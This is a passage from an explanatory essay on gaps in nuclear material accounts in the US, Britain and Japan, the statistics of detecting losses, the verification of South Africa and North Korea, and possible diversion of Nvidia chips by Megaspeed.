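Later official figures mostly concern surplus plutonium and do not revise the 2.4 tonnes. The United States has declared 61.5 tonnes of government plutonium surplus to its military needs. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *U.S. civilian plutonium holdings in December 2012* (2014) divides this total, as of the end of 2012, into 49.0 tonnes of separated plutonium, 7.8 in used fuel, 4.5 disposed of as waste and 0.2 lost to radioactive decay.

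Allender and colleagues found that stocks and waste accounts together also accounted for the plutonium in the wider 1994 inventory, apart from small changes such as decay and remeasurement. The database now records a discard as a transfer from the stock to a waste account, so discarded plutonium stays in the records. But the modern accounts start from the stock that staff had measured by 1994. They can show that little has gone missing since then, but not what happened to plutonium that was already missing.

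### What remains unexplained at Hanford

The 1.6 tonnes left after the Idaho correction consists of about 1.1 tonnes at Hanford (1,134 kg, according to the Department of Energy), 0.1 at Rocky Flats and 0.4 at all other sites. The Department suggested that Hanford's rising waste estimates were probably connected to the gap and said it might review the gap further to take account of them, but it did not say how many kilograms they might explain.

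By a rough calculation, waste could explain about 0.9 tonnes. This total includes the unresolved 1974 discrepancy of 0.4 tonnes and the later revisions, which add 380 kg in the tanks, 110 kg in other solid and liquid waste, and the 22 kg of government plutonium at the commercial site. If all of it had left Hanford's plants without a proper record, only about 0.2 tonnes would remain unexplained there, and about 0.7 tonnes nationwide.

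There is good evidence that Hanford's staff underestimated the plutonium in some of its waste. From 1955 to 1962 they poured liquid from a scrap-recovery plant into Z-9, a trench about 10 by 20 metres. According to Alvarez, operating records show 27 kg of plutonium going in, but later soil samples suggested as much as 150 kg. In the late 1970s crews removed 58 kg from the top 30 centimetres, more than twice the recorded amount. *Plutonium Transport in Vadose Zone Sediments Under Acidic Solution Conditions*, by Baumer, Kersting and colleagues, still gives a range of 40 to 150 kg for what went in. The low end is hard to reconcile with the 58 kg removed.

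Some early waste records are missing altogether. In 2004, workers excavating a Hanford burial ground found a discarded safe containing plutonium, as Arms Control Wonk recounted. It seems to have come from research in the 1940s.

But finding more plutonium in the waste narrows the gap only if accountants had entered that plutonium in the books to begin with. Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a federal watchdog, looked at this in late 1993 at PUREX, the plant that processed about 70% of Hanford's fuel. The plant's accountants started with a calculation of how much plutonium the reactors had made, then subtracted the measured product and a rough estimate of what was in the waste. Suppose the calculation gave 100 kg, the product contained 96 kg and the waste 4 kg. If rough sampling found only 1 kg in the waste, the books would be short by 3 kg, and a better waste estimate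 would remove the shortage.

The result is different if accountants later lowered the production figure to match what the plant had recovered, as they did in some years. They would have entered 97 kg instead of 100, and the books would have balanced. Finding the other 3 kg in a tank would then raise the production estimate and leave the gap unchanged. Alvarez expected better waste data to remove most of the national gap, but the Institute for Policy Studies also calculated that its waste total implied between 0.4 and 3 tonnes of extra production, and plutonium counted as extra production cannot also reduce the gap.

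The tank estimates are also still changing. The 1996 account listed 455 kg of plutonium in Hanford's high-level waste tanks. Alvarez estimated 1,115 kg using data from 2003, and the 2012 update gave 836 kg. The difference between the last two is about a quarter of Hanford's entire gap. Better sampling might narrow the range, but much of the waste in Hanford's soil is 90 or 100 feet down, too deep to dig out.

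## How large were the gaps in other honest nuclear accounts?

One country's plutonium account cannot show how large gaps typically are. Accounts from the United States, Britain and Japan contain other gaps, ranging from about 30 kg to several tonnes. Nobody has traced these to a government concealing its own stock. Some are surpluses, meaning that staff found more material than the records showed.

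### The American uranium account

Highly enriched uranium is the other main bomb material. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that weapons need, and uranium counts as highly enriched once a plant has raised that share to 20%. The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kg of uranium-235.

The U.S. government started work on a uranium account in February 1996, the month it published the plutonium one. It had a draft by January 2001 but four years later refused to release any of it. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists appealed and partly won, and a censored version of the Department of Energy's *Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006) came out in February 2006. The report covers 1945 to 30 September 1996.

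| Entry | Uranium-235 (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Acquired | 864.4 |
| Fed back into enrichment plants | 114.2 |
| Used up in reactors, except naval ones | 56.2 |
| Nuclear tests, wartime use and naval reactors | 31.9 |
| Written off to waste as normal operating losses | 4.9 |
| Inventory differences | 3.2 |
| Diluted to below 20% | 1.5 |
| Censored entries, net (by subtraction) | about 32.2 |
| Stock on 30 September 1996 | 620.3 |

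The 3.2-tonne gap for uranium is larger than the gap for plutonium, but it is only 0.4% of the uranium-235 acquired, compared with 2.5% for plutonium. The Department of Energy reported that its calculated and actual stocks matched to the tenth of a tonne. As in the plutonium account, it had entered the inventory difference as a removal, which helped the balance to close. Outsiders cannot check the sum because the censored entries, which cover exports and secret transactions, are ten times the size of the gap.

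The percentage is low partly because the Department of Energy excluded inventory differences from enrichment cascades, the thousands of connected stages through which a plant passes uranium. A cascade contains uranium at every level of enrichment, and the department could not work out how much of the difference belonged to the highly enriched part. The department reported that the cascade at Portsmouth, Ohio, held 328 tonnes of uranium in September 1990, including 4.4 tonnes of uranium-235. That amount of uranium-235 is more than the whole declared gap, although only a small part of it was in highly enriched uranium.

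The total also offsets shortages at some sites with surpluses at others. Y-12, the Tennessee plant that made uranium parts for weapons, was short by 1,017 kg, while Savannah River had a surplus of 422 kg. Government sites together had shortages of about 2,050 kg and surpluses of about 440 kg, for a net shortage of 1,611 kg. Commercial plants added another 1,544 kg to the shortage.

The largest commercial shortage, 345 kg at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation's plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania, may include uranium that was diverted. Of that shortage, 269 kg arose before 1968. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2010* noted that the U.S. government was still debating whether up to 300 kg of weapon-grade uranium had gone to Israel in the late 1960s from a factory that made naval reactor fuel. Other writers have long identified that factory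 as the Apollo plant. The government's account lists the Apollo shortage in a table of ordinary inventory differences, and nothing about the figure distinguishes it from the others.

### Corrections larger than the gap

The uranium account balances only for uranium-235. When the Department of Energy did the same calculation for all the uranium in the highly enriched stock, it got 731.1 tonnes but held 740.7, a surplus of 9.6 tonnes.

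It blamed missing records of blending at Y-12 before 1976. If a worker mixes 1 kg of 90% enriched uranium with 1 kg of natural uranium, the result is 2 kg at about 45%, which still counts as highly enriched. The weight of the highly enriched stock doubles, but its uranium-235 content rises by only 7 grams. If nobody records the mixing, the books will be badly wrong about total uranium, even though their uranium-235 figure is almost exactly right.

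The surplus was probably larger than 9.6 tonnes. Sites had recorded inventory differences only as uranium-235, so the department left them out of the total-uranium sum. Subtracting only the 3.2 tonnes of uranium-235 would lower the calculated stock to 727.9 tonnes and raise the surplus to 12.8 tonnes. The stockpile therefore had a shortage when measured in uranium-235 and a surplus four times as large when measured in total uranium.

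An even larger correction concerned production. In June 1994 the department had announced that the country had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The later account put the figure at 1,045.4 tonnes, about 5% more. The Department of Energy explained that staff had relied on existing reports that turned out to be incomplete, had not had time to check them against plant records, and had not allowed for fifty years of changing definitions. It also named three specific omissions:

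- The wartime machines at Y-12 had made 1.4 tonnes.
- The Oak Ridge diffusion plant had made uranium enriched to less than 90% between 1945 and 1954. The yearly figures add up to about 6.5 tonnes.
- Portsmouth had continued producing after July 1991. The yearly figures allow at most 3.7 tonnes.

These come to less than 12 of the missing 51 tonnes. The rest must have come from the incomplete reports and changed definitions, but the department did not say how much each contributed.

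The correction is much larger than the declared gap, even after converting it from total uranium to uranium-235. At the minimum enrichment of 20%, the 51 tonnes would have contained about 10 tonnes of uranium-235, three times the gap. The department thought the mistake happened mainly because it had published the 1994 figure without a material balance. Nobody noticed the omissions until staff had to make production, use and stock agree.

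The 1994 figure resembles a baseline declaration more closely than the later account does. Officials compiled it quickly from whatever reports were available, and they had no evident reason to understate production by 5%. They took more than six years to correct it in a draft, and the correction did not become public for almost twelve years.

A smaller correction turned an apparent gain at K-25, the Oak Ridge enrichment site, into an apparent loss. The Department of Energy had reported an inventory difference of −43 kg for the site's whole history, but later found that this figure covered only 1987. The correct total was +113 kg. The 156 kg error came from copying the wrong number, so better instruments would not have prevented it.

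### Britain's surplus plutonium

Britain declared its military plutonium stock in 1998 and published a history of it two years later. The Ministry of Defence's *Plutonium and Aldermaston* records the plutonium that entered and left Aldermaston, the site that makes the nuclear parts of British warheads. By 31 March 1999 Aldermaston had acquired 16.83 tonnes and sent out or used 13.61 tonnes, so 3.22 tonnes should have remained. The measured stock was 3.51 tonnes, a surplus of 0.29 tonnes, or 36 significant quantities.

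The ministry called this a positive inventory difference because it subtracted the amount on its books from the amount in stock. By the American convention it would be −0.29 tonnes. Anyone who compared the two countries' figures without reading the definitions would think both had lost plutonium.

Britain blamed poor record-keeping, especially in the 1950s and early 1960s. Sellafield, the site in north-west England that supplied most of the plutonium, had destroyed its early transfer documents, although summaries survived in its annual accounts. Records from other sites were missing or incomplete. The records did not identify the source of some early receipts, which totalled 0.37 tonnes. A few lost delivery notes could produce such a surplus, because the plutonium would be in the store but not in the books. Overstated removals could also produce one, for example if Aldermaston sent back scrap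 containing less plutonium than the paperwork showed.

The estimate of how much plutonium Britain handled depends on which of these explanations one accepts. To make its table balance, the ministry added the 0.29 tonnes to acquisitions, bringing them to 17.12 tonnes. The International Panel on Fissile Materials then wrote that Aldermaston had "received" 17.12 tonnes. That is correct only if unrecorded deliveries caused the entire surplus, which nobody has established.

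The account also begins only when plutonium arrived at Aldermaston, because the ministry judged that surviving records were not detailed enough to follow it from the reactors through reprocessing. It therefore cannot show whether all the plutonium that Britain produced for weapons reached Aldermaston. The panel estimated that production at about 4.0 tonnes, which is consistent with the declared stock. But the panel had to assume how much of the time the main reactors had worked for the military, so its estimate is too rough to test a discrepancy of 0.29 tonnes.

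Even the two allies' published accounts do not match. Britain reported receiving 0.47 tonnes of plutonium from the United States and sending back the same amount, in transfers whose details remain secret. The panel could not find these transfers in the 1996 American account and suggested that one country had lent plutonium to the other. A fully repaid loan leaves both stocks unchanged, so neither country's balance would show that the other had omitted it.

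The Ministry of Defence warned readers of its summary, *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear Weapons Programme*, "not to overestimate the contribution such historical accounting can make" to verifying disarmament. After spending eighteen months on the subject and looking at the American and South African results, it concluded that no country with a military programme would ever be able to account for all its material without error or doubt. It still thought the exercise worthwhile, because a declaration that roughly agrees with past production is a sign of good faith.

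This position is sensible, but it leaves a large margin for concealment. A government that had hidden 100 kg before the ministry's auditors arrived could have published the same account with a surplus of 0.19 tonnes and explained it the same way.

### Britain's uranium and the Dounreay scare

The second British account, the Ministry of Defence's *Historical Accounting for UK Defence Highly Enriched Uranium* (2006), relied on worse records. The International Panel on Fissile Materials quotes its list of problems. Sites had destroyed many early documents, and some surviving ones did not mention waste. Others gave no enrichment, did not distinguish new uranium from recycled uranium, or had unclear units that the reviewers had to work out. Enrichment alone can change the amount of uranium-235 severalfold, since 100 kg of highly enriched uranium might contain 20 kg of it or more than 90.

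The ministry reported that Britain had used 4.72 tonnes of highly enriched uranium by 2002. The panel reached almost the same total by adding 3.3 tonnes for naval reactors, 0.7 for weapons tests and 0.7 for research reactors. But it thought its naval estimate was accurate only to about 25%, or 0.8 tonnes, so the match is less impressive than it looks. The panel also counted five military research reactors, while the ministry listed four. It believed a site near Dounreay, in northern Scotland, had two submarine test reactors, not one.

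Misread records had already exaggerated one gap at Dounreay. A report on the contents of a waste shaft there gave the impression that 170 kg of uranium-235 had disappeared between April 1965 and September 1968. A government review, summarised by a minister in Parliament (Hansard, 1999), found no evidence of theft, military diversion or an unknown route off the site. Those who wrote the report had misread thirty-year-old records because they did not understand the accounting terms of the time. The review put the true discrepancy at "significantly less than 86 kg", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Dounreay clarifies accounting errors*.

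The same article reports typing errors in figures that Dounreay had supplied to Parliament. Someone had typed 393 kg of thorium as 343 kg, and in other entries 15 kg as 9 kg and 117 kg as 110 kg. Nuclear Engineering International reported that workers dismantling an old fuel plant found 2.29 kg of the site's missing highly enriched uranium, part of it in ventilation ducts.

### Three different problems in Japan

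Japan's plutonium accounts had gaps even under IAEA inspection. In January 2003 the government acknowledged a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg at Tokai, a plant that had been extracting plutonium from used fuel since 1977. This was about 3% of the plutonium that should have come out. By April officials had cut the figure to 59 kg, mainly by raising their estimate of how much plutonium had gone into liquid waste and by allowing for radioactive decay.

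More than two-thirds of the gap disappeared within months, although nobody had recovered any plutonium. The gap probably shrank so quickly partly because the plant's records were decades newer than Hanford's. But the higher waste estimate has the same weakness as the American revisions if analysts derived it partly from the amount missing.

The plutonium at a nearby fuel factory was easier to locate. In 1994 it emerged that about 70 kg, nearly nine significant quantities, had built up as dust inside glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. Inspectors could not measure this holdup accurately in place, so the operator had to clean out the equipment. By late 1996 the operator had reduced the holdup to less than 10 kg.

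In the third case, which involved no measurement, Japan left 640 kg of unused plutonium out of its reports to the IAEA, according to Japanese news reports in 2014. The plutonium was in fresh fuel that a utility had loaded into a reactor at Genkai, in southern Japan, in March 2011. The reactor stayed shut after the Fukushima accident that month, and workers later took the fuel out unused.

The Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *The Current Situation of Plutonium Management in Japan* (2013) supports part of this story. It records 640 kg loaded into reactors in 2011 and none in 2012. It counts loaded plutonium as "actually utilized as fuel", so fuel leaves the separated stock when it enters a reactor, whether or not the reactor runs. The commission's summary for the IAEA gives a domestic stock of 9.3 tonnes, which excludes fuel in reactor cores. The report does not establish that the 640 kg went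 unused; that claim comes from the news accounts.

The commission did disclose the fuel in a reference table, which lists 1,317 kg of plutonium in the Genkai core. Its definition worked as long as fuel was used soon after loading. Once that stopped, the headline figure omitted 80 significant quantities, even though the arithmetic was correct.

By then Japan's yearly differences were small. In 2012 its two plutonium extraction plants and its fuel factory separated, received and shipped nothing. Remeasuring the idle stock still produced apparent gains of 2.7 kg at the newer extraction plant, about a third of a significant quantity, and 0.9 kg at the fuel factory.

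### Sellafield's 30 kilograms

In 2005 Britain reported that about 30 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for at Sellafield, nearly four significant quantities. Newspapers treated the gap as a possible loss. The operator attributed it to measurement uncertainty and said no plutonium had left the site.

The figure was not unusual. In Hansard (1982), a minister listed yearly differences at Sellafield between 1977 and 1982 of +24.1, +20.2, +5.5, −9.9 and −10.5 kg. Some later differences were larger than the one that made the news. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Inventory differences at UK civil nuclear sites in 2016/17* gives an apparent loss of 38.2 kg. The regulator's later figures show apparent losses of 38.5 kg in 2018/19 and 25.2 kg in 2022/23. In 2024/25 there was an apparent gain of 1.1 kg.

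The Office for Nuclear Regulation treats each year's figure in its *Nuclear Materials Balance* as one indicator among several, alongside security measures such as detectors at plant exits. That is reasonable for a single year, but the four recent figures add up to an apparent loss of about 101 kg, and random errors would not usually fall so heavily on one side. This is reason enough to look for a bias, although four years of figures are too few to establish one.

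Operators can sometimes fully explain a recent discrepancy. In 2024/25 the enrichment company Urenco recorded an apparent loss of 5.6 tonnes of uranium at Capenhurst, in north-west England, where the differences in the three earlier years had been about 0.3 tonnes. The uranium was not weapon material, and an investigation accounted for all of it. The records were new and the staff who had written them were presumably still available, which is rarely true of a discrepancy from the 1950s.

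### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gap | Direction | Relative size | Main cause given | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. uranium-235, to 1996 | 3.2 t | Shortage | 0.4% of acquisitions | Measurement, waste and holdup | Open when published |
| U.S. total uranium, to 1996 | 9.6 t | Surplus | 0.9% of acquisitions | Missing blending records | Open when published |
| U.S. uranium production, 1994 figure | 51 t | Understated | 5% of the first figure | Incomplete reports, changed definitions | Over six years |
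| British plutonium, to 1999 | 0.29 t | Surplus | 1.7% of acquisitions | Lost and poor records | Open when published |
| Tokai, 2003 | 206 kg, then 59 | Shortage | 3%, then 0.9% of expected output | Waste estimates, decay | Mostly within months |
| Japanese fuel factory, 1994 | About 70 kg | Holdup | No common base | Dust in glove boxes | Mostly within about two years |
| Japanese reactor fuel, 2011 | 640 kg | Omitted | 6.9% of declared domestic stock | Definition of "loaded" | Public after three years |
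| Sellafield, 2005 | About 30 kg | Shortage | About 0.03% of stock | Measurement | Treated as normal variation |

The percentages are not directly comparable because they are shares of different totals. Britain's surplus is 1.7% of all the plutonium Aldermaston acquired, but most of that plutonium had long since left. The surplus is 9% of the 3.22 tonnes that should have remained. Japan's 640 kg is 6.9% of the stock it declared at home, but only 1.4% if the total includes the 34.9 tonnes it kept in Britain and France. Sellafield's 30 kg is less than 0.03% of a British civil stock of more than 100 tonnes, but most of that stock sat in storage. If the plant had processed three tonnes that year, 30 kg would have been 1% of the material staff had to measure.

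For a baseline declaration, the share of current stock seems the more useful figure, because the declaration states what a country holds now. Britain's Ministry of Defence was confident in the 3.5 tonnes, which it had established with modern methods, and blamed the old ledgers for the discrepancy. If it was right, the declared stock was accurate despite the 9% gap, and the error was in the historical records. By contrast, the published figures for American production and Japan's reactor fuel were themselves wrong or misleading.

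A surplus is as suspicious as a shortage. It shows either that material entered a country's stores without a surviving record or that someone recorded too much leaving. In the first case, more unrecorded material could be elsewhere. A surplus can also hide a loss. If Aldermaston had received 0.40 tonnes without paperwork and then lost 0.11 tonnes, it would still have had a surplus of 0.29 tonnes.

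All these figures come from governments that chose to publish, or from plants under international inspection. The International Panel on Fissile Materials reported that by 2010 only the United States and Britain had declared their military stocks. It suspected that Russia was reluctant to give details partly because its historical accounting system was inadequate. Countries with the worst records may therefore be missing from the table, which would make the typical gap look too small. However, the American and British programmes began in the 1940s, when instruments and bookkeeping were at their poorest, so a country that started later could do better with the same effort.

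## Can an inspector tell an honest gap from a hidden stock?

A material balance can show whether a gap is larger than ordinary measurement error would produce, but at a large plant that error can amount to enough plutonium for dozens of bombs. To tell an honest gap from a hidden stock, inspectors need other evidence, such as operating records, physical traces in old reactors and, for chips, serial numbers.

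### How measurement errors combine

Each of the four figures behind an inventory difference, or MUF, has its own error. Statisticians describe the typical size of an error by its standard deviation, written σ. If the errors are independent, they combine like this:

σ(MUF)² = σ(opening)² + σ(receipts)² + σ(removals)² + σ(closing)²

All four terms are added, even though the balance subtracts two of the quantities, because an error in a subtracted figure distorts the result as much as an error in an added one.

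The table applies the formula to an invented plant that extracts 8 tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel.

| Measurement | Amount (kg) | Uncertainty | σ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium arriving in used fuel | 8,000 | 0.9% | 72 |
| Product leaving | 7,920 | 0.3% | 24 |
| Waste leaving | 80 | 25% | 20 |
| Opening stock | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Closing stock | 500 | 2% | 10 |
| Whole balance | | | about 80 |

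The total of 80 kg is 1% of the year's throughput, which matches the IAEA's standard for such plants. That throughput is realistic too, since Rokkasho, the newer of Japan's two extraction plants, was designed to handle about 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, roughly 1% of which is plutonium.

Most of σ comes from the error in measuring the arriving fuel. If the plant measured its product perfectly, σ would fall only from 80 kg to 76 kg. Halving the error on the arriving fuel would bring it down to about 50 kg, but that is the hardest measurement to improve. Staff have to dissolve intensely radioactive fuel, estimate the volume of liquid in a tank and multiply it by the concentration in a small sample.

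### Where to set the alarm

Inspectors must decide how large a gap must be before they treat it as a possible loss. With a lower threshold, they catch more thefts but also accuse more honest operators. They often accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If errors follow a bell curve, the threshold is then 1.645σ, or about 132 kg at the invented plant.

A loss of exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to make the loss look smaller as larger. To be detected 95% of the time, a loss has to exceed that threshold by another 1.645σ, for a total of 3.29σ, or about 263 kg.

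| Plutonium actually missing (kg) | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 80 | 26% |
| 132 | 50% |
| 200 | 80% |
| 263 | 95% |

The test is therefore almost useless for detecting the theft of one significant quantity, 8 kg, which raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to 6%. To detect 8 kg with 95% confidence, the plant would need a σ of 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput. Marvin Miller, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did a similar calculation in 1990 for the plant planned at Rokkasho and also found that the smallest reliably detectable loss was more than 200 kg a year.

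An alarm is weak evidence of cheating when cheating is rare. If one plant in a hundred lost 263 kg a year to a secret programme and the rest were honest, inspectors checking 10,000 annual balances would get 95 alarms from the cheating plants and 495 from the honest ones. Only about one alarm in six would point to actual cheating, so an alarm is a reason to investigate but a poor basis for an accusation.

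Adding up several years' results can help inspectors detect a loss. If someone took 80 kg a year for ten years, the total loss would be 800 kg. Random errors of 80 kg a year would combine to only about 253 kg, so inspectors would have a 94% chance of noticing. But if the error were a bias that repeated every year, it would also grow to 800 kg, and the chance of detection would still be 26%. The American plutonium account seems to have had this kind of bias for decades.

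### What more frequent balances, seals and cameras add

An operator can also close the books every month, after only about 670 kg has passed through the plant. The errors on arriving fuel, product and waste then shrink to about 6.5 kg in total. The errors on the opening and closing stock stay at 10 kg each, because the tanks and pipes hold the same amount whether the balance covers a month or a year. The monthly σ is therefore about 16 kg and the detectable loss about 51 kg.

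Testing twelve times a year also raises the risk of a false alarm. If each test has a 5% chance of one, an honest plant has a 46% chance of at least one during the year. Keeping the yearly risk at 5% requires a higher monthly threshold, which raises the detectable loss to about 67 kg. That is still a quarter of the loss needed for detection with one annual balance. Inspectors would also learn of the loss within weeks, although a well-prepared country could make weapon parts faster than that. A thief who takes 5 kg a month remains hard to detect with either method.

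Seals and cameras make some measurements unnecessary. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they can check the seal the next year instead of remeasuring the contents, so the container adds no new error to the balance. Cameras and radiation detectors at the exits can reveal a removal too small to show up in the accounts. A thief then has to defeat the equipment as well as keep the amount taken within the measurement error.

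A seal shows only that nobody has opened a container since the inspector closed it, and a camera records only what happens after it is installed. A baseline declaration mostly concerns what happened before inspectors arrived, so old gaps are much harder to judge than new ones.

### Could a government hide an arsenal in the margin?

The 2.8 tonnes missing from the American plutonium account equals 350 significant quantities of 8 kg each. It could be enough for more than 350 weapons, since the Department of Energy has declassified the fact that 4 kg is enough for one. If an honest government can have a gap this large, a dishonest one could keep hundreds of bombs' worth of plutonium and blame the same causes. The plutonium would also be easy to store. It would take up about 140 litres, less than a bathtub, although the owner would have to keep it in many separate pieces to prevent a chain reaction.

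This matters most if countries try to disarm completely. A few hundred hidden warheads change little when two rivals each have several thousand, but if both have promised to keep none, the side hiding them could threaten the other without fear of retaliation. The acceptable error therefore shrinks as the permitted number of weapons falls, while the error in the old accounts stays the same.

It is harder to say whether 2.8 tonnes is within normal uncertainty. If the government's measurements of the 111.4 tonnes it acquired had a shared uncertainty of 1%, σ would be 1.1 tonnes and the alarm threshold 1.8 tonnes, so the American gap would exceed it. With an uncertainty of 2.5%, which seems possible for the instruments of the 1940s and 1950s, the threshold would be 4.6 tonnes and the gap would fall below it.

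The main reply to the disarmament argument is that a gap in the accounts need not be a stock of usable plutonium. Much of the 2.8 tonnes is probably in waste, and some may never have existed. The figure of 350 bombs is an upper limit, which would apply only if all of the plutonium existed, had been separated and was in someone's possession.

But a government that controls its own ledgers could hide plutonium without leaving a gap. It could hide 300 kg by recording 300 kg too much in its waste, and its books would still balance. The published gap therefore doesn't prove cheating or show the most that could be hidden. That maximum depends on how far the records could be wrong before someone noticed.

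Other evidence narrows that limit. Steve Fetter, an American physicist, has argued since the early 1990s that inspectors could compare production records with physical evidence left at the plants. To remove 300 kg of plutonium from a reactor's history, a forger would have to change its power logs, its fuel delivery records and the records of the plant that processed the fuel, and make them all agree. Former employees could still contradict the records. A government hiding an arsenal would also need people to guard and maintain it, and any of them might talk.

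In *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), a committee of the U.S. National Academies judged that inspectors could verify declared stocks at declared sites with methods that existed or were within reach. It considered hidden stocks a harder problem, to be addressed with a combination of records, inspections and intelligence. This seems right, but it applies better to hundreds of finished weapons, which need a considerable organisation, than to a few cans of plutonium that very few people could keep in a locked room.

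### Reading a reactor's history in its graphite

Fetter called the study of such physical evidence "nuclear archaeology" in a 1993 article. Its best-developed method applies to reactors built from graphite, a form of carbon that slows neutrons so that uranium absorbs them more readily. Operators replace the fuel many times, but most of the graphite stays in place for the reactor's life. The neutrons that turn uranium into plutonium also change trace impurities in the graphite.

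Boron is one such impurity. It has two natural forms, boron-10 and boron-11, and boron-10 absorbs neutrons far more readily. The longer the reactor runs, the less boron-10 remains relative to boron-11. Inspectors can measure this ratio in small graphite samples from many points in the reactor and calculate how many neutrons passed through each point. They then use a computer model of the reactor to estimate how much plutonium the fuel near each point produced, and add up the results. Because boron-10 eventually runs low, they use other elements, such as titanium, for reactors that ran a long time.

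American researchers tried the method in the 1990s on a reactor at Trawsfynydd, a power station in Wales. Specialists generally expect it to be accurate to within a few per cent when they have good samples and know the reactor's design. That accuracy would be enough to expose a government that declared half of what it had made. A forger also can't easily change the atoms inside a reactor core.

An error of a few per cent is still a lot of plutonium in a large programme. The nine Hanford reactors made 67.4 tonnes, so a 2% error would be 1.3 tonnes, slightly more than the whole inventory difference at Hanford. For a country that had made only 50 kg in a single graphite reactor, a 2% error would be 1 kg, far too little for a bomb. The method is most useful for small programmes, where the old accounts are also easiest to check in other ways. The five Savannah River reactors, which made about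 a third of American plutonium, used heavy water instead of graphite, so inspectors would have to look for traces in other permanent parts.

Graphite also shows only how much plutonium a reactor made, not where the plutonium went. If Hanford's graphite showed that the reactors had made a tonne less than recorded, much of the site's gap would disappear. If it confirmed the recorded production, inspectors would still have to find the missing plutonium in the waste.

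Inspectors need different evidence for uranium. An enrichment plant leaves behind large amounts of depleted uranium, and Fetter proposed measuring the proportions of uranium-234 and uranium-235 in it. These proportions depend on whether the plant was making reactor fuel or weapon material.

### How inspectors tested South Africa's declaration

South Africa gave the IAEA its first serious test of whether it could verify that a country had declared all its nuclear material. The country had secretly built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. Its initial report that October listed the highly enriched uranium but did not explain that much of it had come from bombs. President F. W. de Klerk revealed the weapons programme only in March 1993, so inspectors spent more than a year checking the inventory while the government hid what the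 material had been for.

The hardest task was establishing how much highly enriched uranium a pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, had produced before it closed in 1990. The uranium-235 that entered the plant should have equalled the amount that left it in enriched and depleted uranium, but the agency's first calculations showed apparent discrepancies. There is so much depleted uranium that a small error in its measured uranium-235 content has a large effect on the balance. If a plant has 300 tonnes of depleted uranium and overstates the uranium-235 content by 0.01 percentage points, the error is 30 kg, which is more than one significant quantity.

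Because a better balance alone could not settle the matter, inspectors also used the plant's old operating records to work out how much highly enriched uranium it could have made. South Africa let them visit sites beyond those it had declared and talk to people who had worked there. After de Klerk's announcement, the agency added weapons specialists to the team. They reviewed records of how the bombs had been dismantled and went to the Kalahari Desert, where South Africa had drilled two shafts for nuclear tests. In 1993 the agency concluded that the amounts the plant could have produced were consistent with the declaration.

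"Consistent with" is weaker than "equal to", so a small hidden amount could have passed the same test. Britain's Ministry of Defence had this case in mind when it doubted that any country with a military programme could account for everything. South Africa was also an unusually favourable case because it had a small programme, one main source of weapon uranium, surviving records and a government that had decided to give up its bombs.

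North Korea's declaration failed a similar test on a far smaller quantity. In 1992 it declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had separated from damaged fuel once, in 1990. One form of plutonium slowly decays into americium, so the proportion of americium shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. Samples that the IAEA analysed from the site pointed to several separations in different years. Ninety grams is about a hundredth of a significant quantity, and no statistical test of the amount would have set off an alarm. The inspectors became suspicious because the chemistry did not match North Korea's account.

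### The Megaspeed chips

Chip counts don't have the measurement error that plutonium inventories do, but a gap in a chip count can be just as hard to interpret. The clearest current example is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power and became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within three years. The case concerns American export controls, which bar the sale of advanced AI chips to China. No country had declared Megaspeed's chips under an agreement.

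Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025, according to customs records analysed by Bloomberg and summarised in Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025). When Nvidia checked the company's sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 processors, according to Bloomberg, as quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The difference is about 50,000 processors, or 37% of the imports. Epoch AI estimated the gap at about 111,000 H100-equivalents, because most of the missing processors seem to be from the Blackwell generation, which is much faster than the H100.

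Before anyone had published these numbers, officials had begun to suspect that some of Megaspeed's chips had gone to China, though they had no conclusive evidence. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) reported that an American export official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia in September 2024 and found Nvidia equipment still in boxes. Some smugglers show inspectors boxed equipment and later ship it elsewhere. Megaspeed had also split off from a Chinese gaming company, and a human resources manager told the newspaper that most of its directors were based in China.

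Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia said in October 2025 that its staff had visited Megaspeed again and found no evidence of diversion. Its later statements were less definite. *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Nvidia described the processors in mid-November 2025 as "where they are supposed to be" and said a month later that it had identified "substantially" all of them.

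Nvidia said it had found the missing hardware in additional warehouses but did not say how many chips were there, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia had also told Washington that it had visited eight data-centre operators. Two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment, and Nvidia declined to comment on this. A warehouse could legally hold 50,000 processors, but without a count, nobody outside can check whether the warehouses account for the gap.

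There are several possible innocent causes:

- **Storage.** Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a new American permit system was due to start. A company that buys early to avoid a new rule may well receive chips faster than it can install them. The boxes seen in September 2024 have a similar explanation, because large shipments had begun only that June.
- **Timing.** Stanciuc reports that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 processors in November 2025. If Nvidia had finished its count before they arrived, they would explain about a third of the gap and leave roughly 32,500.
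- **Double counting.** The import total combines records from Malaysia and Indonesia. Any servers that moved from one country to the other could appear in both.
- **Sites missing from the list.** Nvidia's description of Megaspeed's data centres differed from the company's own. Some chips could have been running legally at a site that Nvidia had not visited.

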